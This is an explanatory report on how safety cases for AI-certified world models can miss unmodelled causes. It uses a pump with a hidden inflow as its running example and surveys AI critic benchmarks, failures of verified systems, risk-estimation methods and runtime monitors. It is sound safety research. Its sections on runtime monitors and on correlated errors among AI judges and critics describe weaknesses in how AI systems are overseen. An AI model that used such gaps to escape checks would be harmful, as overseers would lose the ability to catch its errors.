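Li and colleagues tested this on simulated measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The radon level depended on uranium and on whether the measurement came from the basement or the first floor, but the initial model used only uranium. The data table included the floor, along with two irrelevant columns, county and soil. Of CriticAL's twenty critiques, five were significant at the 1% level. Four of these named the floor, and the fifth correctly noted that the model got the range of radon levels wrong but did not identify the cause. A language model that could see the data but did not run tests often prompted revisions that added every available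 column.

The missing variable was one of only three unused columns, and it was labelled. If Li and colleagues had deleted that column, a good statistic might still have shown that the residuals clustered around two values, but the critic would have had to guess that the clusters corresponded to floors of a house.

On real datasets, revisions based on CriticAL's critiques beat the original human-written models by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases.

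Success depends on choosing a good statistic. Suppose the billing department's inflow readings were in the pump's data table. An obvious check would compare the average residual on days of high and low inflow. With 100 records, the difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors, because the fitted slope has absorbed most of the inflow's effect. A regression of pressure on both pump setting and inflow would give the inflow a t-value of about 30.

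More recent systems have adopted the same division of labour. *auto-psych* (2026), which automates research in psychology, uses CriticAL's procedure as the critic in its modelling loop. The critic reports only significant ways in which the current model fails to reproduce human behaviour, and is not allowed to propose a new one. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) uses similar checks to detect and repair faults in statistical programs written by language models. Without such checks, a faulty program can seem correct because it runs and returns numbers.

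Newer language models still tend to include too many variables. In *Unsatz*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) had nine current language models investigate 80 simulated systems. Some systems had recorded channels that carried only noise or an altered copy of another channel, and the instructions warned about this. Even so, 115 of the 127 final models for those systems included predictions for at least one of these channels. In a safety audit, including an unnecessary variable is less serious than omitting a necessary one, since a company can afford a few unnecessary meters.

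### Naming a variable that nobody recorded

A critic has to draw on general knowledge to name the real, unmetered inflow. Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2024), in *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs*, tested this by deleting variables from known causal graphs and asking language models to identify them. In the open-ended version, each model made five suggestions. A second language model, which was given the answer, picked the best of the five and rated how close it was to the deleted variable.

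GPT-4 had the highest average score, 0.73 out of 1. Scores for confounders varied widely. On a graph of proteins in cells, GPT-4 scored 0.95 and the weakest model scored 0.10. Models were better at supplying a step between a known cause and a known effect than at naming a variable with no recorded causes of its own, such as the inflow. They may therefore be more useful for finding unmodelled pathways than outside influences.

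The test was much easier than a real audit. The models were told that a variable was missing and exactly which other variables it was connected to. For the pump, this would be like asking what else affects both the pump setting and the pressure, and an engineer who knew to ask that would already doubt the certificate. A model could also score highly if only one of its five guesses was good, but an engineer would not know which of the five to believe. Several of the graphs are decades old, and Sheth and colleagues could not rule out that they were in the models' training data.

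Sometimes the data can show where a variable is missing. *Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) starts from a graph that contains unnamed hidden variables and uses several language models to infer what each one is from the variables around it. This could help with the neighbouring pipe, where FCI shows that the pump setting and the pressure share a hidden cause. It would not help with the original pipe, because FCI cannot tell whether a hidden cause exists there.

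Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, described four published medical studies to four language models, listed the variables each study had adjusted for, and asked for three unmeasured confounders. The suggestions were all plausible. For example, every model named genetics and exposure to hazards at work for a study of smoking and pulmonary fibrosis. But nobody knows what confounded these studies, so Xiang and colleagues could judge the suggestions only by plausibility.

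The models also assessed whether a hidden variable could explain each result, and three of the four largely based their verdicts on the size of the E-value. A critic who reasoned this way would find the pump model reassuring, because its robustness value of 77% looks high.

### Testing a guess without new data

Some researchers have tried to check such guesses by having a language model make up the missing measurements. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) introduces ProCI, a method in which a language model names a possible confounder, chooses a type of probability distribution for it, and estimates the distribution's parameters for each person from that person's records. ProCI then draws a value for each person and adds the values to the data as a new column.

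The made-up values depend only on the records, the language model's general knowledge and chance, so they contain no new information about the people. The pump shows why this matters. Suppose that a language model suggests an unmetered inflow and draws a value for each day from a normal distribution with variance 0.001 and mean

−0.65X + 0.3Y

This happens to be the true distribution of the inflow, given that day's pump setting and pressure. A regression of pressure on the pump setting and the made-up inflow then gives the correct pump effect of 2. But suppose the language model wrongly assumes that the operators ran the pump harder when the inflow was high, and uses the mean

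0.35X + 0.3Y

The regression then gives a pump effect of −1 and fits the logs exactly as well. The method can recover the right effect only if the language model starts with a correct account of how the operators behaved, and the logs can't be used to correct that account if it is wrong.

ProCI checks for missing confounders by having the language model make up the outcome each person would have had under the other treatment, then testing for any remaining link between treatment and the two outcomes. If the test finds one, the language model adds another confounder. The justification is that language models have enough world knowledge to predict these outcomes with little bias. That assumes most of what the test is supposed to establish, and a pass may show only that the made-up values are consistent with one another.

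Language models had mixed results when suggesting confounders. For a study of job training, one model sensibly suggested criminal records, employment history and access to childcare. The main measure of success was the accuracy of the estimated effects. When GPT-4o supplied the confounders, the error on new data fell from 0.149 to 0.040 with one estimation method but rose from 0.147 to 0.322 with another.

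Zhu and Liu (2025), in *VIGOR+*, instead check whether the made-up variable improves a statistical model's fit, and give the language model feedback until it does. They tested the method on data from 10,000 pairs of twins, asking whether being the heavier twin affected the chance of dying within a year.

| Round | Suggested confounder | Improvement in fit (target 0.01) | Could it differ between twins in a pair? |
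|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How well the placenta worked | 0.002 | Yes |
| 2 | Genetic susceptibility | 0.0045 | Only if the twins are not identical |
| 3 | Quality of prenatal care | 0.0112 | Hardly, because they have the same mother |

Zhu and Liu conclude from the first two rounds that a plausible variable may be statistically useless. The third round shows that a variable can also pass the statistical test without being a confounder. Each pair has a heavier and a lighter twin, and care that both received cannot explain which of them was heavier. The estimated effect still moved from −0.0092 to −0.0055 after that round, closer to Zhu and Liu's benchmark of about −0.005. The first suggestion is the most convincing of the three because the placenta can nourish one twin better than the other.

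### Looking for hidden causes by experiment

A critic who can run experiments can check a guess much better. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In each of up to 16 rounds, a language model places test particles and observes how they move. It then submits a law of motion in Python and an explanation in words. The instructions warn that the physics may differ from ours but do not mention hidden objects.

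Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the eleven models, passed half of the worlds within five attempts. The strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure. In one such world, twenty visible bodies and ten invisible ones pull on the test particles. In a run that Wiemann and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5.5 attributed the unexplained motion to a general pull towards the centre. The astronomers who proposed Vulcan made the opposite mistake, adding a hidden body when the law was wrong.

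A model could also make good predictions from a wrong explanation. In a world where gravity weakens unusually slowly with distance, Qwen 3.5 predicted the particles' motion almost perfectly using an ordinary inverse-square law.

The choice of experiments mattered too. In another world, the force periodically switches between attraction and repulsion. One run of Claude Opus 4.7 followed particles for a long time and discovered this. A second run, which differed only in its random seed, followed them for shorter and shorter periods, over which the force seems constant, and confidently submitted the wrong law. A critic who tests the pump only at moderate settings could miss a relief valve that jams in the same way.

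The newer models in *Unsatz* could run more powerful experiments. Within a budget, they could hold one variable fixed, give another a sudden push, or start a system from unusual conditions. A model solved a system if its final program accurately predicted the system's behaviour under conditions the model had not seen. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models each solved between 17 and 24.

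Hidden quantities again made systems harder for the models. Among most of the systems that change over time, the models succeeded in 71% of attempts when every quantity was recorded, 23% when at least one was hidden, and 12% when two or three were. But hiding a quantity was not the main difficulty. When Ji and colleagues reran 18 of the systems with every hidden quantity recorded, four models' successes rose only from 8 to 17 out of 72.

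The models found it easier to detect that something was hidden. In those 18 systems, they could buy an "assay", a direct reading of one hidden quantity. Across 162 attempts, the nine models used an assay in 122, and in 76 they continued until they knew exactly how many hidden quantities there were. The final program had the right number of hidden quantities in 69 attempts, but only 8 of these succeeded, about the same rate as in the other attempts. The models usually failed because they wrote the wrong equations.

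This is partly encouraging for a safety case, because a critic can be useful without getting the equations right. If someone suggests that water might be entering from somewhere else, the water company has enough reason to look for the source and install a meter. But the company cannot buy an assay of a cause that nobody has named. The option of buying one also hints that something may be hidden, and the pump logs contain no such hint.

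Of the 230 programs that passed the test, 25 had the wrong number of hidden quantities, so passing did not prove that a model had identified the right ones. A lack of data was not the main reason for failure, because in 55% of the failed attempts, someone who knew the right form of the equations could have fitted them successfully to the experiments the model had already run.

Some results are more positive. The agent in *Schema* (2026) writes its understanding of an unfamiliar environment as a program, then tests and revises it. It solved all 21 public games in a benchmark where the rules are hidden. However, a player who has misunderstood a game's rules can find out by making a move that fails, whereas the pump model would give no sign of failure before the handover.

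A critic must also act on the clues it finds. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested agents on tasks where the environment contained a complete solution. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, the agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. On a second benchmark, they saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have thought that using the solution would be cheating, so the figures may exaggerate the problem. But an AI auditor with access to the company's files could plausibly open a maintenance report that mentions the side channel and carry on checking the equation without following it up.

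### Causes that the model's language cannot express

There is little evidence on whether critics can find a cause that the world model's language cannot describe. Every system in *Unsatz* is a program in the same modelling language the agents use, so that language can always express the right answer. In *DiscoverPhysics*, the agents write their laws in Python, which can express almost any law. One of its worlds has an extra dimension of space, an idea physicists have discussed for a century. These benchmarks test whether a language model will consider an unusual idea it already knows, which is easier than conceiving of something new.

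In the pump example, a critic may not need a new idea, because an AI critic can already describe a side channel in English. The engineers' language for closed pipe networks cannot describe one, and the difficulty is noticing that limit. Researchers could test whether critics notice it by giving them a model in such a language and a description of the site, then counting how many object to the language itself. None of the benchmarks above does this. The experiment would still not cover the unconceived alternatives that worry Stanford, because the researchers would have to know the missing cause in advance.

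AI critics have done much better on systems that are fully written down. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, after two years of expert review had missed it. The attack effectively halves the key's strength, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

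An unknown line of attack is a kind of missing pathway, so this is evidence that an AI can find something experts have overlooked. But HAWK's specification was public and complete, and anyone could check the attack against it. A similar critic could do very well at finding errors in the pump equation or in a proof about it. To find the side channel, it would need information about the site, and someone would have to inspect the pipes to confirm its suggestion.

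### Whether several critics are better than one

If each critic has a 30% chance of naming the side channel, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten independent critics will name it. If all ten think of the same things, the chance is still 30%.

The suggestions that Xiang and colleagues collected overlap a great deal, even though the models came from four different companies.

| Study | Suggested by all four models | Suggested by three |
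|---|---|---|
| Smoking and pulmonary fibrosis | Hazards at work, genetics | Environmental exposure |
| Weight loss and back pain | Physical demands of work, sleep | None |
| Alzheimer's drugs and survival | None | Socioeconomic status, severity of disease |
| Industrial pollutants and high blood pressure | Diet | Physical activity, hazards at work |

The models may have agreed in some cases because they were right. But if a study's real confounder was unusual, asking a fourth model would probably have added little.

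Larger studies have found the same pattern in ordinary test questions. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, and that language models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Choosing an answer is different from thinking of a missing cause, so these figures may not carry over exactly, but they are a reason not to count one AI's approval of another's world model as an independent check.

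The *Unsatz* results give a rough idea of how much several models can add. Together, the nine models solved 54 of the 80 systems, only six more than GPT 6 Astra solved alone. They would have solved about 78 if their successes had been independent. Claude Fable 5.1 solved two systems that GPT 6 Astra did not, compared with about 15 expected under independence. Some systems were hard for every model, and omissions that are hard for every critic matter most in a safety audit.

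Critics with different information are likely to help more. At the anticoagulation clinic, staff interviews and investigations of past incidents revealed problems that both workshops had missed. The water company could give one AI critic the site drawings and another the maintenance records, and interview the operators about days when they changed the pump setting without recording why. If the side channel is missing from the drawings and the records, both AI critics may overlook it, but the operators have seen it.

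## What has defeated verified systems, and whether the remaining risk can be given a number

Even several critics with different information will miss some causes, so a safety case needs an estimate of how often the missed causes matter. Engineers have been proving computer systems correct for decades, and testers and attackers have searched many of those systems for faults. Their findings are the best available guide to how guarantees fail, because the proof of a program also relies on a model of the network, disk and processor around it.

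### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the research systems IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data, and a machine-checked proof shows that the servers follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers read the code, disturbed the network and disk during tests, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

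The study found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. This is a success for verification, because mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. Eleven of the 16 were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. These parts typically total only a few hundred lines.

| What the developers assumed | What really happens | Result |
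|---|---|---|
| Each read from the network returns a whole request | A read can return part of a request | A Verdi server crashes |
| The network delivers every message exactly once | The network can drop or repeat messages | Chapar's users see outdated data |
| The log on disk never ends in a half-written entry | A crash can interrupt a write | A Verdi server cannot restart |
| Memory for nested function calls never runs out | It is limited | Verdi's lead server crashes when another falls more than 500,000 requests behind |

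Many programmers could have named these network and disk limits. The memory limit was harder to notice because the function that crashed came from verified code. The proof did not represent this kind of memory, so it did not cover what happens when that memory runs out.

A search routine in Java's standard libraries had a similar fault for about nine years. Jon Bentley had published a proof of the same algorithm, but the proof ignored the limit on how large a computer's integers can be. The fault appeared only with very large lists and was discovered when it broke someone's program.

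One of the specification bugs suggests a useful check for world models, which is to remove a feature and see whether verification still passes. IronFleet's servers recognise repeated requests and carry them out only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and did not consider it part of the property they set out to prove.

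The water company could likewise ask the operators for a setting they would never hold on a day of normal inflow, then run the verifier on it. The operators might well name a setting of 3, which the verifier certifies. The company would then learn that its model lacked something, even if nobody mentioned the side channel.

Developers of verified cryptography report the same pattern. According to Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, bugs have appeared repeatedly over the past decade in unverified wrappers and interface code, while large verified components have had none. Developers and users often found these bugs through manual review and testing.

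An outside critic disputes how much of Cryspen's own code the proofs cover. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports that Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, computed a different function from the standard. The error had been there since the first version in August 2024. Proving that the program matched this specification would have exposed the mismatch, but the developers had set the proof checker to accept that part without checking it, even though their status page listed the component as verified.

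### Two proofs with a gap between them

The WPA2 protocol protects most Wi-Fi connections. A device and a router first agree on a secret key, in an exchange called a handshake, then use it to encrypt their messages. According to *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020), researchers published proof sketches for the handshake in 2005 and considered it secure. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) adds that the encryption also had a security proof, and that for over a decade nobody found any attack except guessing the password.

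In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protocol without guessing the password. The encryption is secure only if a certain counter never repeats a value with the same key. But the standard allowed a device to install a key it already had, which reset the counter. The key stayed secret, so the attack did not contradict the handshake result. Neither proof covered the step in which the handshake passes the key to the encryption.

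The IEEE, which maintains the standard, adopted a countermeasure. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed it, as well as their own earlier countermeasure, which they had defended only with informal arguments. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to show the flaw. Their model includes features that seem unrelated to security, such as a power-saving mode.

Cremers and colleagues also had to change what the model could express. Models of this type traditionally treat encryption as unbreakable without the key, so a repeated counter value has no consequences in them. Once the attacker in the model could benefit from a repeated value, the known attacks appeared. Cremers and colleagues proved that certain countermeasures prevent these attacks and a much larger class of others, but they knew which cause to add to the model because someone had already found it.

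### What seL4's proofs leave out

The seL4 operating system kernel is a good example of how to handle omissions. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code does only what its specification allows, and they stated that the proof assumed the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler.

In 2013 another proof showed that seL4 can stop programs from passing information to each other except through permitted channels. The proof explicitly excluded timing channels, in which one program can learn something about another by measuring delays. These can arise when programs share a processor and affect how long each other's operations take.

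David Cock and colleagues studied timing channels on seL4 in 2014 with about 2,000 hours of measurements. Defences that had worked very well on older processors worked less well on newer ones, which also introduced new channels. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, hardware flaws that leak information through timing and affect a large share of modern processors.

The developers had stated that seL4's theorems did not cover timing, so none of this contradicted them. But a user who reads "proved to enforce confidentiality" may not know about the exception. Identifying timing as the missing cause was also not enough to include it, because a processor's instruction manual gives too little information about timing to build a complete model.

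### Where verification held

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, which began in 2012. At the start, a red team easily took control of an ordinary quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt the software of several vehicles with verified components. In 2015 a red team had six weeks to attack Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. The team started with access to one part of the onboard computer but could not reach the flight controls. This result is better evidence of security than years without a reported attack, because we know who tried and for how long. The test covered only attacks through software, so it does not show whether the helicopter would survive an unexpected gust.

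Random testing provides similar evidence about CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in C compilers. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translations from CompCert's verified core, but they found bugs in parts the proof did not cover. In one case, the processor model omitted the limit on the size of a number an instruction could hold.

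The proofs that Anthropic published in October 2026 cover far more programs, with a narrower claim about each. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), developers had already written test programs that feed random inputs to the 123 libraries. Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks.

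The proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a model of the Linux operating system, a fixed amount of memory, and a single-threaded program. They do not cover library functions that no test program calls, or faults caused by two threads interfering with each other. A library may also contain bugs that give a wrong answer without crashing.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., November 2026) describes proofs for the software library behind the Signal messaging protocol. The proofs connect the protocol's security to the unmodified machine code that people run. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and a small trusted program checked them. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 130 hours to read them once.

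Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about such work but thinks the trusted part is still huge. When proofs took years, researchers' reputations depended on proving something worthwhile, and other experts reviewed and built on the results. Keles roughly guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of verified software a thousandfold, without a matching increase in people to read the definitions. Keles therefore wants developers to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have proved.

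### Why the record does not give a failure rate

In 2016, a list like this one would have included WPA2 as a success, because nobody had yet reported the flaw it already had. Such lists are also biased in the other direction, because broken proofs usually get more publicity than verified systems that work for years.

To estimate how often proofs fail, we would need to know how many verified systems there are and how hard people have searched each one for omissions. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys verified systems in practical use, which helps with the count. Search effort matters just as much. Suppose researchers have thoroughly searched ten of 50 such systems and found a serious omission in six. If nobody has searched the other 40, the share of all 50 with a serious omission could be anywhere from 12% to 92%. A random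 sample of systems, each searched for the same length of time, would give a much narrower range.

When two teams search the same system independently, their overlap gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. The two workshops at the anticoagulation clinic, which listed 61 and 72 hazards, had at most 30 in common. If finding a hazard in one workshop made it no more likely to turn up in the other, the total would be at least

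61 × 72 / 30 = 146

The workshops found 103 different hazards, 30 of them in common, so at least 43 would have escaped both. The real number is probably higher, because obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither. The overlap cannot reveal a side channel that every team overlooks.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A certificate gives the probability of harm if its world model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the possibility that such an argument is wrong. Let X be the harm and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

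P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a certificate puts the probability of harm at 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously flawed, and harm would follow in 1% of such cases. Model flaws then add 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ to the risk, which makes the overall risk about 100,000 times the certified figure. A better proof that reduced the certified figure to 10⁻¹⁵ would leave the total at about 10⁻⁴.

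For the pump, the first term is already about 10⁻¹⁵. With the controller at 3, the missing inflow causes harm about 90% of the time, so even a 1% chance of such an omission makes the risk about 0.9%.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into a wrong theory, a wrong model and a wrong calculation. A machine-checked proof addresses only the third. Suppose an auditor gives a 0.1% chance that the theory of water flow is inadequate, a 2% chance that the pump model is inadequate even if the theory is adequate, and a 1% chance of a mistake in the calculation. The chance of at least one failure is then 3.1%. Checking the calculation by machine reduces it to 2.1%, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the model.

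That reduction is worth having because calculation errors are common. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that found errors in about 1–2% of drug doses, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* with errors in about 11% of statistical results. They use retractions as a guide to how often whole arguments are flawed. One model estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

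If the argument behind a risk estimate of one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher than stated but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a flaw could just as well mean a lower risk, but only for ordinary probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. We learn little about the total risk from a figure that small unless the argument behind it is almost equally certain.

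Another objection is that this reasoning makes every safety argument hopeless, since any argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same calculation for redundant components, also assuming that their failures are independent. If two teams model the pump from the same logs, their errors are not independent, because both will leave out the inflow. The errors in a proof from the logs and a trial on the real pump are much closer to independent.

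The formula is more convincing as a warning than as an estimate. An auditor who replaced the two figures of 1% with 0.1% and 0.01% would get a risk of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁴, and it is hard to see what evidence would show which figures are right. The company can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. If that is one in a million at a setting of 3, it needs grounds for thinking that the chance of an omission like the inflow is below about one in 900,000, and nobody could justify that claim for a model fitted to two columns of data.

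### Errors over many steps

An AI system may act thousands of times under one certificate. If the world model has a probability e of being wrong in some relevant way at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it stays right for n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ

This is the formula in the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. If e is one in 10,000, a model has only a 37% chance of staying right for 10,000 steps, which is about a week for a controller that reads its gauge every minute. For a 99.9% chance of a week without error, e would have to be about one in ten million.

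The proof does not give a value for e. The engineers could estimate it from prediction errors in the logs, but the pump model makes no unusual errors there, so they would conclude that e is close to zero. That estimate would be wrong as soon as the controller took over.

The independence assumption also fits omissions poorly, because a site either has a side channel or does not. Suppose that 1% of pumping stations have a side channel that makes the model wrong at one step in 100, and that the model is perfect everywhere else. The average error per step is again one in 10,000. But over 10,000 steps the model stays right at 99% of stations and almost certainly fails at the rest, whereas the formula predicts success at only 37%.

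Treating errors as independent can therefore be far too pessimistic for a single station but far too optimistic for a company that copies one model to 1,000 similar stations. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits a cause present at all of them, there is a 1% chance that every station is unsafe at once. A calculation that treated the stations as independent would predict about ten unsafe stations and practically rule out all 1,000 being unsafe.

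### Estimating the share of causes not yet seen

Incident records can show how often new causes are still turning up. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimated probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a water company has investigated 200 incidents, and 30 causes each account for exactly one of them, the estimate is

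30 / 200 = 15%

We can justify this estimate by treating each incident in turn as if it had come last and checking whether its cause appears among the other 199. For 30 incidents it does not, so each of those would have been a surprise. The estimate is fairly precise for a record of this size. If ten causes had occurred exactly twice, its standard error would be about three percentage points.

We can try the method on the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. Fourteen of the 16 have a listed trigger, such as a lost packet or a crashed server. Five of these 14 have a trigger that none of the others share, which suggests a 36% chance that the next bug would have a new trigger. With so few bugs, the standard error is over 20 percentage points. The researchers also looked for each bug in the other systems, which made repeats more likely and the estimate probably too low.

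The method's main assumption is that the incidents are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them would have been equally probable. Companies break this assumption whenever they learn from an incident. If they fix each cause once they find it, old causes become rarer and the next incident is more likely to have a new one. The estimate also depends on how finely investigators divide causes. Splitting "valve failure" into a dozen types creates more causes that occur only once.

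Replacing the operators with a controller breaks exchangeability. While the operators compensated for the inflow, it caused practically no pressure violations, so it would not appear among the 200 incidents. After the handover, it could cause most violations. The 15% refers to how often new causes would have appeared if the operators had stayed.

Even when the assumption holds, the method estimates only how often new causes occur, not how much damage they do. A new cause could be a faulty sensor or a burst main.

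### What running without failure can show

The company could instead test the finished controller and count failures, which doesn't require a complete model of what causes them. But this is practical only for modest claims about how rarely the controller fails. To show with 95% confidence that it exceeds the pressure limit in fewer than one reading in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 independent readings without a violation. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, it needs about three billion, which would take more than 5,000 years to collect at one reading a minute.

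In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a safety-critical software system has run for some time without failing, and we had no useful information about it beforehand, it has only about a 50% chance of running equally long again without failing, so a year without failure is weak evidence that the system will run for the next ten years without failing.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, so its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. This is only probable because a car with exactly that failure rate would still complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. They also warn that the inference fails if conditions change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Similarly, readings from one dry summer would not show how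 the pump controller copes with a wet winter.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines a record like this with the confidence that a proof provides. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues set out the approach in 2011. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a full prior distribution for the failure rate, which experts can rarely justify. The conservative version needs only one or two beliefs from them, and uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic result.

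Suppose an auditor believes with probability θ that the model omits nothing that matters, so that the controller never violates its specification. The worst prior puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a single failure rate q. After n readings without a failure, the probability that the next reading is a failure is

(1 − θ) q (1 − q)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

We then choose q to make this as large as possible. If q is high, the controller would almost certainly have failed already, and if q is very low, the next reading is unlikely to be a failure. The worst value of q is close to 1/n when θ is high.

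| Belief that nothing is missing (θ) | Worst-case risk at the next reading, after 100 clean readings | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 360 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |

These bounds are much better than those from testing alone. A thousand clean readings can show only that the failure rate is below about one in 330, with 95% confidence. The method also suits omissions better than the per-step formula, because it allows for a model that is either always right or always wrong. If the auditor can justify a 90% probability that nothing is missing, the controller has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs.

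But the belief θ has to come from outside the test. A proof can support it by ruling out mistakes in the controller's program, and so can an inspection of the pipes. The engineers who certified the pump might have put it at 99% only because they could think of nothing they had left out. The clean readings must also come from the controller itself, so years in which the operators ran the pump safely would not count. At a setting of 3, the inflow causes a violation 90% of the time, so the test would soon reveal it, but only by causing the harm that the certificate was supposed to prevent. The method is therefore most useful where a failure during testing does little harm, or where a first period of use carries little risk.

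### How nuclear regulators treat missing causes

Nuclear regulators have worked with this problem since the 1970s, when engineers began calculating the probability of reactor accidents by listing the sequences of events that could lead to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance distinguishes uncertainty about a model's numbers, about which model to use, and about what the analysis leaves out (*completeness uncertainty*).

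If analysts know they have left out a cause, such as earthquakes, the guidance allows them to add it, show by a cautious calculation that it contributes little, or limit the decision so that the cause does not affect it. The guidance does not ask for a probability for causes that nobody has thought of. Regulators instead rely on safety margins, monitoring, and defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that do not all depend on the same assumptions. A plant must keep these layers even if its calculated risk is low.

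The record of nuclear power supports this caution. By the end of March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and accidents had melted fuel in at least five of them, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 2,900 reactor-years, while regulators commonly aimed for less than one in 10,000. The comparison is rough, because the reactors differed greatly in design and age. The three meltdowns at Fukushima also had a common cause. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed disabled most of its backup generators.

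The water company could apply the same approach by fitting a relief valve that opens mechanically when the pressure nears 4. The valve would respond to high pressure whatever caused it, so the engineers would not have to identify the side channel. With a 1% chance that the model omits something like the inflow, the risk at a setting of 3 was 0.9%. If the valve failed to hold the pressure down in one of every 1,000 cases, for reasons unrelated to the inflow, the risk would fall to about nine in a million.

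The company can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, unlike the chance of an omission. But if the engineers calculated the valve's size from their own model, which does not include a side channel, the valve could open on time and still be too small for the water coming in.

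## Whether monitoring during use reveals an omission in time

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a runtime monitor, a program that compares observations with the world model's predictions while the system is in use. It is meant to react at the first sign that the model is wrong, sooner than a safeguard like a relief valve, which opens only when the pressure is already close to the limit. If the observations and predictions disagree, a trustworthy backup takes over, because many systems, such as the controller of a moving car, cannot safely just stop.

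A monitor can detect the effects of a missing cause that nobody has named. When the pump controller sets X = 3, the first reading will typically exceed the certified model's prediction by about 14 of the model's standard deviations, which is overwhelming evidence against the model. But that reading will probably also be above the limit, so the alarm would come too late.

### Deriving a monitor from the model

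In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive the monitor from the model used in the safety proof. They reject monitoring only the safety limit itself because a tank whose water level has passed the maximum has already overflowed.

The example is a tank with water level x and maximum m. A controller sets the net flow f into the tank, at most 1 litre per second in either direction, and sets it again within ε seconds. The flow must never be able to overfill the tank before the controller can change it, so f can be at most (m − x)/ε.

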